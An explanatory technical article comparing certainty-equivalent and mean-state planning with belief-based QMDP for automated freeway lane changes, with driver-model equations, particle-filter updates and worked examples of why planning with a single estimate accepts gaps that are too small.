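# Planning with a point estimate or a full belief in automated driving: certainty equivalence and QMDP

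## The driving problem: known positions, unknown driving styles

An automated car measures the traffic around it, predicts how that traffic will move, and uses the prediction to choose its next manoeuvre. Cameras, radar and lidar measure the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly. But the car can only infer from other drivers' behaviour how large a gap they want, how hard they are willing to brake, and how much they care about anyone else's progress. These quantities are the hidden driver parameters.

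A certainty-equivalent planner uses a single estimate of the hidden parameters and treats it as true. QMDP, a method for making decisions under uncertainty, considers all the possible values, works out how good each action would be under each one, and averages the results. The two methods can accept different gaps in the same traffic.

An automated car in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway has to reach the leftmost lane within a kilometre. There is a gap in the next lane, with another car coming up behind it. If that car's driver is content to follow closely, the lane change is routine, but a driver who likes a lot of space will have to brake hard. The two drivers can look identical just before the manoeuvre. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates this setting, and the definitions here use its formulation.

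### The lane change as a decision problem

The state contains everything that affects what happens next. It includes each car's position along the road, its lane position, and its speed along and across the road. For every car except the automated one, it also includes the driver's hidden parameters, which are eight numbers in this model.

In each time step of 0.75 s, the automated car takes one of ten actions. Nine of them combine speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with starting a lane change to the left, starting one to the right or staying in the lane. The tenth is to brake as hard as the car ahead makes necessary.

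The car receives a reward of 1 for reaching the left lane within the distance limit. In each step, it loses λ, the safety weight, if any vehicle, including itself, brakes harder than 4 m/s², and another λ if any vehicle drops below 15 m/s. Each of these is an unsafe event.

When the planner knows the full state at every step, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, rewards and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted a little.

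The car chooses the action with the higher Q. As an invented example, suppose that merging now gives a 90% chance of reaching the left lane and a 20% chance of one unsafe event, while waiting gives 60% and 2%. With λ = 1 and no discounting, Q is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 for merging and 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58 for waiting, so the car merges. With λ = 2, Q is 0.50 for merging and 0.56 for waiting, so it waits.

The real car does not know the full state, because the state includes the drivers' hidden parameters. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds observations and a model of how likely each observation is in each state. In the lane-change model, the car observes the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so its only uncertainty about the present state is about the drivers' hidden parameters.

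Since the planner cannot look up the state, it works with a belief: a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything observed so far. A policy now maps beliefs to actions, and the action value becomes

Q(b, a) = expected value of (reward now + γ · V(b′)),

where b is the current belief, γ the discount factor, b′ the belief after the next observation, and V(b′) the expected total reward from there on. The b′ is easy to overlook. A full POMDP solution takes into account that the car will know more in a second than it knows now, and that its own actions affect how much more. Solving a POMDP of this size exactly is out of reach, so every practical planner approximates, and the approximations differ mainly in how they treat b and b′.

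Hidden driver behaviour can be represented by one of two motion models instead of eight continuous numbers. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017), each other car follows either a constant-speed or a constant-acceleration model, and the belief is the probability of each.

### Two formulas for a human driver

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulated drivers follow two rules from traffic research. The first, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap g to the car ahead, and Δv, the speed at which it is closing that gap:

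acceleration = α · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/g)²)

G = g₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(α·β))

On an empty road only the first two terms matter. The car's acceleration is α from rest and shrinks to zero as v approaches the desired speed v₀. The exponent is usually set to 4, and Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, keep that value when they fit the model to German motorway traffic. G, the gap the driver wants, is the sum of a standstill distance g₀, the distance covered in T seconds, and an allowance that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The allowance depends on β, the braking rate the driver finds comfortable. When G is larger than the actual gap, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

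The second rule decides lane changes. MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes", first applies a safety condition: the car that would end up behind must not have to brake harder than a limit b_safe. After that comes an incentive condition,

own gain + p · (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold,

where each gain is the change in that car's IDM acceleration if the lane change goes ahead. The politeness p sets how much other people's losses count. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, a paper by the model's originators, presents the first condition as protection against critical lane changes and collisions, and the second as a weighing of the driver's own advantage against that of others.

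Sunberg and Kochenderfer took typical parameter values from the traffic-simulation literature and adjusted some of them so that the normal driver falls exactly halfway between the other two:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap T (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance g₀ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration α (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
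| Comfortable deceleration β (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness p | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking limit b_safe (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Suppose the automated car moves in 30 m ahead of each of these drivers, with both cars at 30 m/s. The aggressive driver wants a gap of exactly 30 m and slows at 0.7 m/s². The normal driver wants 47 m and brakes at 3.0 m/s². The timid driver wants 64 m and brakes at 3.9 m/s², just short of an unsafe event, and a gap one metre shorter would cause one. Despite the label, the timid driver is therefore the dangerous one to cut in on.

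In MOBIL, the driver types differ in the weight they give to other drivers' accelerations, which is 0 for aggressive, 0.5 for normal and 1 for timid drivers. Suppose a lane change would raise a driver's acceleration by 0.6 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.9 and raise the old follower's by 0.1, so the followers lose 0.8 in total. An aggressive driver ignores this loss and changes lanes. For a normal driver the sum is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so they also change lanes. For a timid driver it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so they stay.

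Both rules come from research on traffic flow, which is mainly concerned with reproducing realistic jams, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer name them as the main weakness of their study. An IDM driver reacts only to the car in front, but a real driver may start making room for the automated car, or closing the gap, before it has moved. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) had to drop three of its 60 recorded stretches of car-following from the fit because the driver was already anticipating a merge from the adjacent lane and the models fitted badly.

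### Style and momentary noise

Even with a perfect estimate of the eight parameters, a planner could not predict a driver exactly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer add a random amount to the IDM acceleration at every step, drawn from a triangular distribution between −α/2 and α/2, which is up to 0.7 m/s² either way for the normal driver. This randomness is aleatory, meaning that observation does not reduce it. Uncertainty about the parameters is epistemic, because the driver has a particular time gap, for example, which the planner can estimate more precisely by observing the driver.

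*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* separates two kinds of uncertainty within one statistical model. It represents uncertainty about the parameters with a distribution over their values, and random variation with an error term. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) includes the method in its benchmark because of this separation. A conventional fit returns only the best value for each parameter, without recording how uncertain that value is.

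The distinction matters in practice because style persists while noise averages out. The normal driver's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 m/s² in one step, but 0.09 m/s² when averaged over ten steps. A preference for a two-second gap shifts the braking in the same direction at every step of the manoeuvre.

There is decent evidence that real drivers have fairly stable styles. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review, cites a study that fitted the IDM to helicopter recordings and found significant differences between types of driver. In *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025), a measure based on how jerkily a vehicle moves stayed roughly constant for each driver. The differences in mixed traffic were mainly among individual vehicles, more than between automated and human-driven ones.

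Real driving noise is harder to handle than simulated noise because it is correlated over time. After fitting the IDM, Zhang and Sun found that a driver who brakes a bit more than the formula predicts tends to keep doing so. The correlation fades over about five seconds, and on their fitted curve, two deviations 0.75 s apart correlate at nearly 0.9. A method that assumes independent noise at every step will therefore treat one moment of inattention as several separate pieces of evidence about driving style and become overconfident too quickly.

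### One update of the belief

Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observation by multiplying the old probability of every parameter set by how likely the observed motion is under that set, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With eight continuous parameters and a nonlinear driver model, the result has no simple formula, so a particle filter approximates it with a large collection of guesses, or particles, each of which is one complete set of parameters. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) uses a particle filter because it can represent beliefs of complicated shape. It contrasts this online estimation with offline fitting, which can use far more data and computing time but averages out the differences between individual drivers.

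Sunberg and Kochenderfer run one filter per car, with 5,000 particles when all the parameters can vary independently. A smaller example with three particles shows how the filter works. All three have a desired speed of 30 m/s and the normal values for everything else except T, which is 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s. The driver is travelling at 30 m/s when a car moves in 45 m ahead at the same speed.

The filter first puts each particle's parameters into the IDM to predict the speed 0.75 s later: 29.5 m/s for T = 1.0, 28.9 m/s for T = 1.5 and 28.0 m/s for T = 2.0. (The actual filter also adds random noise to each prediction.) It then receives a speed measurement, say 28.9 m/s.

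Next comes the weighting. Each particle gets

weight = max(0, 1 − 2·|measured speed − predicted speed| / α),

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls in a straight line to 0, following the triangular shape of the noise. With α = 1.4 the particle with T = 1.5 gets 0.94 and the one with T = 1.0 gets 0.19. The one with T = 2.0 missed by 0.9 m/s, more than the noise can explain, and gets nothing. If a particle predicts the wrong lane, the filter multiplies its weight by 0.05.

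Last, the filter resamples by drawing a new collection of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Here about 83% of the new particles would have T = 1.5 and 17% would have T = 1.0. The filter then uses the new particles in the next step.

Repeated resampling can reduce the particles to copies of a few, which then cannot adapt when new evidence contradicts them. The standard remedy is to add a little artificial noise. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, an earlier version of the lane-change study, perturbed 10% of the new particles at each step. Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, perturbed the best-fitting 20%.

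### Why a cruising car reveals so little

On an empty road, the same three particles each have a desired speed of 30 m/s and are already travelling at that speed, so the IDM gives them zero acceleration and predicts 30 m/s for the next step. They therefore get equal weights whatever speed the sensors measure, and the belief about T does not change. The planner can still learn a lot about v₀ from a minute of such driving.

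Yet T decides the outcome of a cut-in. If the automated car moves in 30 m ahead, a driver with T = 1.0 s brakes at 1.6 m/s², while a driver with T = 2.0 s brakes at 6.0 m/s², far past the limit for an unsafe event. In their 2017 simulations, Sunberg and colleagues found that desired speed was easy to estimate because the cars spent most of their time near it, but the parameters that govern a reaction to the automated car were harder to estimate.

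Following another car in steady traffic gives limited information about a driver's parameters, because the constant gap an IDM driver holds at constant speed depends on several of them at once. For example, a driver with a 4 m standstill distance and a 1.4 s time gap keeps about 47 m at 25 m/s, and so does a driver with 1.5 m and 1.5 s, if both have a desired speed of 33.3 m/s. *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) shows formally that observations from a steady start behind a leader at constant speed cannot determine a unique set of IDM parameters. The leader has to change speed. Even with a varying leader and almost perfect measurements, the paper's search found two drivers who were hard to distinguish, one with a standstill distance of 10.6 m and a time gap of 2.79 s, the other with 8.4 m and 2.90 s. With realistic measurement error, more drivers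 become hard to tell apart.

Estimating each IDM parameter requires a particular kind of driving: free cruising for v₀, steady following for g₀ and T together, accelerating on an open road for α, and closing in on a slower car for β. In *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kesting (2013) fitted the IDM to a drive through congested city streets with no free cruising and got a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h. The data could not rule out that value because the driver had never been free to pick a speed. Freeway cruising determines the desired speed but not the driver's reactions. Treiber and Kesting also estimate that a sound fit needs about 300 s of data, while a car that has 1,000 m to cross the freeway at 30 m/s has 33 s.

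Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a filter on recordings of real traffic. It estimated each driver's desired speed and the size of the random noise, but left the gap parameters at default values. On a US highway, it predicted positions five seconds ahead with a typical error of 5.9 m, slightly better than the 6.2 m from assuming that every car holds its speed. On German motorways, it did much worse than that assumption, with an error of 8.0 m against 2.4 m. They suspect the default gap parameters, which would fit the pattern, though other explanations are possible.

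Zhang and Sun found that where the data contain little information about a parameter, the estimate falls back on the prior, the distribution of drivers assumed before any observation. Cruising speed can still help estimate the other parameters if the prior links them. Suppose a single "aggressiveness" number fixed all eight parameters, so that people who drive fast also follow closely. A desired speed of 30 m/s would then imply a time gap of 1.8 s, and watching a car cruise would be enough to infer it. If the parameters are independent, the belief about the time gap still runs from 1 to 2 s when the automated car has to decide whether to pull in.

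## What certainty-equivalent and mean-state planning are

When an automated car decides whether to take a gap in traffic, its filter holds thousands of guesses about each nearby driver. A certainty-equivalent planner reduces these to one guess per driver and plans as if that guess were correct.

Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, give a definition that covers every version of the idea. Start with the MDP, the problem in which the planner knows the full state, and find its optimal policy π. Then choose an estimator, which is any rule that turns the history h of observations and actions into a single state ŝ(h). The certainty-equivalent policy is

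action = π(ŝ(h)).

The planner estimates the state, then chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. The formula does not use the spread of the belief. If two planners both estimate a time gap of 1.5 s, they choose the same action, even if one belief is concentrated at 1.5 s and the other is spread between 1 and 2 s.

The planner updates its estimate after each observation and replans from the new one, but it computes each plan as if the current estimate were correct.

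The older textbook version of certainty equivalence replaces every random quantity with its average, including future noise. Bozkurt and colleagues keep the noise, and so do the driving planners. In the planners' simulations, drivers still speed up and slow down at random, and only their driving style is fixed.

### Three ways to pick the estimate

The simplest estimate is that every driver is "normal". Sunberg and Kochenderfer use a planner like this as a baseline. It ignores the history and gives every driver parameter values halfway between timid and aggressive. In their simulated populations, each parameter varies uniformly between the timid and aggressive values, so the normal driver is also the average driver. A planner that averages its belief would assume the same about a car it had only just seen.

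Sunberg and colleagues instead used the most likely parameters, which they took from the particle with the highest weight. This estimate can jump from one step to the next while the belief as a whole barely changes. Their filter resamples before each new weighting, so a particle's weight depends only on how well it predicted the latest speed. That prediction includes random noise, so a particle may get the highest weight by chance.

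The mean-state planner uses the average of the belief. Sunberg and Kochenderfer write its rule as

π(b) = the action a that maximises Q_MDP(E[s], a),

where E[s] is the average state under the belief b, and Q_MDP is the action value when the planner knows the full state. The averaging affects only the hidden parameters, and it happens before the planner evaluates any action, not afterwards as in QMDP.

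At every 0.75 s step, the filter updates the belief and the planner computes each driver's average parameters. The planner then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates action values by simulating many possible futures and concentrating on the actions that look promising. Sunberg and Kochenderfer allow 1,000 simulations per step, each looking up to 40 steps (30 s) ahead. The car then carries out the best action.

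The three estimates can differ a lot for the same driver. Suppose the belief assigns a 60% probability to a time gap of 1.0 s and 40% to 2.0 s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s and normal values for everything else. The automated car is considering moving in 30 m ahead of the driver, with both cars at 30 m/s.

| Planner | Estimated time gap (s) | Predicted braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driver | 1.5 | 3.4 |
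| Most likely parameters | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mean state | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The real driver would brake at either 1.6 or 6.0 m/s². The mean describes a driver who, according to the belief, does not exist.

The mean also depends on how the engineer writes the parameter down. Van de Water and Willems (1981) make this objection in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, using a quantity a that one can equally well write as b². Averaging a and averaging b before squaring give different answers for the same system. A driver's time gap has the same problem. If gaps of 1.0 and 2.0 s are equally likely, the mean is 1.5 s and the predicted braking in the cut-in above is 3.4 m/s². An engineer could just as reasonably store the inverse, the number of cars per second that would pass at that spacing. Those values are 1.0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, which corresponds to a time gap of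 1.33 s and predicted braking of 2.7 m/s².

Van de Water and Willems avoid the ambiguity by instead finding the best action for each possibility and taking the mean of those actions. Averaging makes sense for a throttle setting, but not for a choice between merging and waiting.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's mean-state planner simplifies further by estimating one number per driver, "aggressiveness", and deriving all eight parameters from it. They kept this version even for simulated traffic in which the eight parameters were independent, because it performed better there too. In that traffic, the planner infers a driver's time gap partly from their cruising speed, although the two are unrelated.

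### Where a single estimate is enough

Certainty equivalence began in economics as a theorem about choosing a series of actions when later actions can respond to new information. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. The result covers only the first action, which is all a planner needs if it replans at every step. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits the original theorem to Herbert Simon (1956) and describes his own version as a generalisation.

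The conditions are that the system is linear and the cost quadratic. A one-dimensional example shows why the mean is then sufficient. Suppose a car wants to sit in the middle of a gap, and x is its distance from the middle in metres, which it knows only roughly. It can shift by u, and its cost is (x + u)² + u², the squared distance that remains plus the squared effort. If the belief about x has mean m and variance σ², then

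expected cost = (m + u)² + σ² + u².

The shift u does not affect the variance term, so the best shift is −m/2 however uncertain the car is. If x is certainly 2 m, the best shift is −1 m and the cost is 2. If x is equally likely to be 0 or 4 m, the mean is still 2 m. A shift of −1 m is still best, with an average cost of 6, compared with 8 for a shift of 0 or −2 m. The uncertainty raises the cost of the best shift by 4, which is the variance of x.

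This works because the benefit of shifting slightly further is linear in x, so its average over the belief equals its value at the mean. At the mean, the cases in which the car shifts too far cancel those in which it does not shift far enough. With most other cost functions, the benefit is not linear in x, and these cases no longer cancel.

Over several steps, the future cost must also stay quadratic, which linear dynamics ensure, and the action must not change the accuracy of the estimate. In a linear system the action leaves the accuracy unchanged, because a known shift moves every guess about x by the same amount. The standard case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the noise is also Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Stanford's lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) derive the solution backwards from the last step. At every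 stage, the expected remaining cost is a quadratic function of the estimate plus a constant that contains all the uncertainty. The best action is a fixed multiple of the estimate, and that multiple does not depend on the noise.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, gives a numerical example. Each period, the state keeps 90% of its value, and the action and random noise with standard deviation σ add to it. As σ varies from 0 to 3, the best action stays at about −0.52 times the current state, while the noise adds about 28σ² to the total cost.

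Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, find that a decision-maker who wants protection against a wrong linear-quadratic model can keep the same optimisation step and change only the forecasts that go into it.

The Gaussian assumption matters less than the other two. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that in discrete time estimation still separates from control when the noise is not Gaussian, although the estimate is harder to compute. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that separation in continuous time involves subtle, often overlooked difficulties even with Gaussian noise.

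Derpich and Yüksel mainly examine an influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse. For linear systems with quadratic costs and possibly nonlinear sensors, the theorem states that certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions do not affect how accurately the controller knows the state. Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof of the "only if" direction. In their counterexample, a sensor reports only the sign of the state, and only at every other step. Planning with the mean is optimal there even though actions affect what the controller learns. The "if" direction still holds, so planning with the mean is optimal whenever actions have no effect on accuracy.

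The lane change meets none of these conditions. The IDM contains a fourth power and a squared ratio, the penalty for an unsafe event is all or nothing, and the car chooses from ten separate actions. Cutting in on a driver also reveals their time gap, so the car's actions affect what it learns.

### A limit on the loss in other problems

Bozkurt and colleagues bound how much a certainty-equivalent policy can lose in a general partially observed system. They use costs instead of rewards, over a fixed number of steps N. Apart from a technical condition that the known-state problem has an optimal policy, they make two assumptions.

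The first assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar states have similar costs and lead to similar next states under the same action. The function F_c limits the difference in cost between two states a given distance apart. The function F_P limits the difference between their distributions of next states, measured by the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

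The other assumption is that the estimation error is finite. The error at step t, written η_t, is the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, in the worst case over all possible histories. The theorem is then

extra cost from step t onwards ≤ 2α_t

α_t = ε_t + sum over τ from t to N−1 of [δ_τ · Lip(V_τ+1) + ε_τ+1]

with ε_t = F_c(η_t) and δ_t = F_P(η_t) + η_t+1.

Here ε is the error in the immediate cost from using the wrong state, and δ is the error in predicting the next state. V is the optimal cost when the state is known, and Lip(V) is the steepest rate at which V changes with the state, which converts an error in position into an error in cost. The factor of 2 arises because errors can make the estimated cost too low for the chosen action and too high for the best one.

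If F_c and F_P are proportional to distance, the bound is proportional to the estimation error. The theorem holds for any estimator, so the mean is special only in the linear-quadratic case.

One of the paper's examples resembles the driving problem. The controller measures the physical state exactly, but some fixed parameters of the system are unknown, so η is only the error in the parameter estimates. If that error shrinks fast enough, for example exponentially, the bound stays finite however long the problem runs.

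Bozkurt and colleagues also describe a type of problem for which certainty equivalence is unsuitable, in which the controller can take a sensing action that reveals the true state but incurs a penalty. A certainty-equivalent policy never takes this action, because it acts as if the state were already known. If the penalty is small, a policy that occasionally senses may do better. A car probes in a similar way when it edges towards a gap to see how the driver behind responds.

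### What the bound gives for a lane change

The car does not know other drivers' parameters, and the theorem does not cover this uncertainty because the penalty for hard braking is not smooth. In the earlier 30 m cut-in, without noise, a driver with a time gap of 1.62 s brakes at 3.98 m/s², which incurs no penalty, while a driver with a time gap of 1.63 s brakes at 4.03 m/s², which incurs a penalty of λ. Random noise could have smoothed out this jump, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer scale the noise down wherever it might cause a hard brake, so a driver just under the limit stays under it.

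V jumps at the same place, because once the car has moved in, no later action can prevent that first hard brake. Lip(V) and the bound are then infinite. The dynamics are not smooth either, because MOBIL has a threshold for changing lanes, so a tiny difference in politeness can change which lane a driver ends up in.

Even if we leave out the infinite term and count only the immediate costs, the bound guarantees nothing. The smoothness condition allows F_c to include a constant that stays the same however small the error is, and Bozkurt and colleagues use such a function in another example. Here the constant would have to be about λ, so over 40 steps the bound is at least 2 × 40 × λ = 80λ. A planner that caused a hard brake at every step would incur only 40λ in braking penalties.

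An engineer could soften the penalty, for example by having it rise steadily from 0 at 3 m/s² to λ at 5 m/s², but estimation error would then be the problem. If the belief about the time gap is spread evenly from 1 to 2 s, the mean is off by 0.25 s on average, or about 1.1 m/s² of braking in this cut-in. This corresponds to a penalty error of about 0.55λ per step, or 22λ over 40 steps. The theorem's factor of 2 raises the bound to about 44λ, not including any error in the dynamics.

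More driving does not necessarily lower η, because η is the worst case over all histories, including one in which every driver cruises and reveals nothing about their time gap. If the parameters were closely linked, so that a driver's cruising speed determined the others, η could fall within seconds and the bound for the softened penalty could become informative.

Estimating a single aggressiveness number adds another error. Bozkurt and colleagues extend the theorem to planners that estimate a simplified state, but the bound must then cover the differences between all the states that the simplification treats as the same. If the parameters are independent, drivers with the same estimated aggressiveness can want anything from 1 to 2 s, and more observation does not remove that part of the bound.

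The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss can be far smaller, so none of this shows that the mean-state planner drives badly.

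## Why planning with one estimate accepts gaps that are too small

The bound on a certainty-equivalent planner's loss is too loose to show whether the planner merges badly. A more direct argument rests on four premises:

1. The penalty depends on the hidden parameters of the driver behind, and it jumps from 0 to λ when that driver brakes harder than 4 m/s².
2. The belief about those parameters is still wide when the car has to choose a gap.
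3. The single estimate describes a driver who would brake less hard than that.
4. The planner gains nothing by leaving more room than the estimated driver needs.

If all four conditions hold, the planner moves in ahead of some drivers who then brake too hard, without predicting any penalty. The jump in the penalty is part of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's reward, and the belief is wide because a cruising driver reveals little about their preferred time gap.

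### A merge into a 40 m gap

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 28 m/s and moves in 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, so the follower is closing at 2 m/s. The IDM, with its exponent at 4, gives these first reactions for the three standard drivers:

| Driver | Gap the driver wants (m) | Braking at 40 m (m/s²) | Smallest gap without a penalty (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 97.5 | 5.0 | 45.3 |
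| Normal | 64.9 | 3.2 | 36.4 |
| Aggressive | 42.2 | 0.9 | 26.0 |

Suppose one number, aggressiveness, sets all the parameters, from 0 for the timid driver to 1 for the aggressive one, and the belief is uniform over that range. Its mean, 0.5, is the normal driver. Braking falls steadily as aggressiveness rises and drops below 4 m/s² at about 0.30. Under this belief, there is therefore about a 30% chance that the driver would brake hard enough to incur the penalty. The mean-state planner considers only the normal driver, who brakes at 3.2 m/s², so it predicts no penalty.

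It would also accept smaller gaps than this one:

| Gap (m) | Predicted braking of the mean driver (m/s²) | Drivers who would exceed 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 45.3 | 2.4 | 0% |
| 43.6 | 2.6 | 10% |
| 41.8 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 40.0 | 3.2 | 30% |
| 38.2 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 36.4 | 3.98 | 50% |

The mean-state planner predicts zero penalty in every row, so it gives the 45.3 m and 36.4 m gaps the same safety score. But the merge is safe with any driver in the population at 45.3 m, and has only about an even chance of being safe at 36.4 m.

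This simplified example covers only the follower's first reaction and leaves out the random noise in their driving. The IDM may also exaggerate the braking. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) describes the model as keeping braking within the driver's comfortable rate in normal situations. The normal driver's comfortable rate is 2.0 m/s², but they brake at 3.2 m/s² here, so the cut-in is already outside those situations.

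The even belief is also a simplification, because if one number set every parameter, the filter would soon infer it from the follower's cruising speed. Suppose instead that the parameters are independent and the filter has identified only the follower's desired speed, 30 m/s. A driver with average values for the other parameters would brake at 3.7 m/s², which is under the limit, but roughly 40% of the possible drivers would exceed it.

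Sunberg and Kochenderfer's own mean-state planner estimates only aggressiveness, so its errors depend on the follower's speed. For the driver cruising at 30 m/s, it would infer an aggressiveness of 0.2, predict braking of 4.4 m/s² and reject the 40 m gap. For a driver cruising at 35 m/s, with the automated car at 33 m/s, it would infer 0.65 and accept any gap of at least 42.2 m. If the parameters are independent and this driver is average in everything but desired speed, they would brake at 4.5 m/s² when the gap is 42.2 m.

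### Averaging before or after the threshold

The mean driver's braking is close to the average braking over the whole belief. In the 40 m merge, the two are 3.2 m/s² and 3.1 m/s². The error arises when the planner applies the 4 m/s² limit only to the mean driver's braking.

The mean-state planner computes Q(E[s], a), the value of an action for the average driver. The quantity that matters to the car is E[Q(s, a)], the average of the action's values over all the drivers it might be dealing with. Suppose a share p of those drivers would exceed the limit, and the drivers do not differ in any other way that affects the value. Then

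Q(E[s], a) − E[Q(s, a)] = pλ, if the mean driver stays under the limit

Q(E[s], a) − E[Q(s, a)] = −(1 − p)λ, if the mean driver exceeds it.

In the first case the planner overrates the merge, by 0.3λ at 40 m. In the second it underrates the merge.

According to *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026), bounds on the difference between solving a problem with its uncertainty and solving it at the mean go back to Madansky (1960). These bounds rely on Jensen-type inequalities, which apply to functions that curve the same way throughout. For such a function, the error from using the mean always has the same sign. The braking penalty is flat on both sides of the limit and jumps at the limit, so the sign of the error depends on which side the mean driver falls on.

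The same problem arises when a limit is a hard constraint instead of a penalty. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that enforcing a constraint only at the mean of the belief is convenient to compute but does not control the probability of breaking it.

A wrong value does harm only if it changes the decision. Operations researchers therefore measure the value of the stochastic solution, which *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) defines as the expected gain from including uncertainty in a problem instead of solving it with expected values. If this gain is small, using the mean may be a good choice.

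For the lane change, suppose that merging into the 40 m gap gives a 90% chance of reaching the left lane, and that waiting gives 60% with no risk of an unsafe event. These two figures are invented. The safety weights are the five that Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested:

| Safety weight λ | Merging, at the mean | Merging, averaged over drivers | Waiting | Expected loss from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
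| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.90 | −1.50 | 0.60 | 2.10 |

At a weight of 0.5, the planner has the wrong value for merging but makes the right choice. At weights of 2 and above, it makes the wrong choice, and the loss grows with the weight.

### Why a higher safety weight does not help

An engineer who finds that the car merges too aggressively would raise the penalty weight λ. In the table, this has no effect on the mean-state planner. Its predicted penalty is λ × 0, so it merges at λ = 8 just as it does at λ = 0.5.

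Random noise adds no risk to the planner's model either, because Sunberg and Kochenderfer scale it down near the braking limit. Without this scaling, the normal driver might brake up to 0.7 m/s² harder than the IDM predicts, and a very high weight would make the mean-state planner keep the predicted braking below 3.3 m/s². That would raise the smallest acceptable gap from 36.4 m to 39.6 m, but about a third of drivers would still exceed the limit at that gap, even without noise. Raising the weight further would not increase the gap, because the planner's model contains no driver who needs more room.

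Raising the safety weight still makes the car more careful where the planner predicts some risk, for example around a driver the filter has already identified as timid, but not around drivers about whom the filter has little information.

### When the mean is too cautious

Suppose the gap is 36 m, and the belief gives a 70% probability to an aggressiveness of 0.7 and 30% to a timid driver. The mean is 0.49, and a driver with that value would brake at 4.1 m/s², so the mean-state planner predicts that the penalty is certain. The more likely driver would brake at 3.1 m/s², so the probability of a penalty is only 30%. With λ = 0.5 and the same chances of success as before, the planner computes a value of 0.40 for merging and 0.60 for waiting, so it waits. Averaged over the two drivers, the value of merging is 0.75.

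So planning with the mean does not always make a car aggressive. But a car that waits by mistake loses some road and can decide again 0.75 s later, while a car that merges by mistake has already made someone brake.

### Why the planner ends up near the limit

The reward includes nothing extra for leaving other drivers room, and waiting for a bigger gap uses up road. So if a 36.4 m gap comes first and appears to carry no penalty, the planner takes it.

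The planner makes this mistake more often when it can choose among several gaps. Suppose each follower has an aggressiveness of 0.3, has left a gap of 38.5 m, and would brake at 4.3 m/s² if the automated car moved in. For each follower, the filter independently estimates 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its estimates are right on average. The planner rejects the gap as too small if the estimate is 0.1 and accepts it if the estimate is 0.5. It merges if it accepts at least one gap, which happens half the time with one follower, three times in four with two, and seven times in eight with three.

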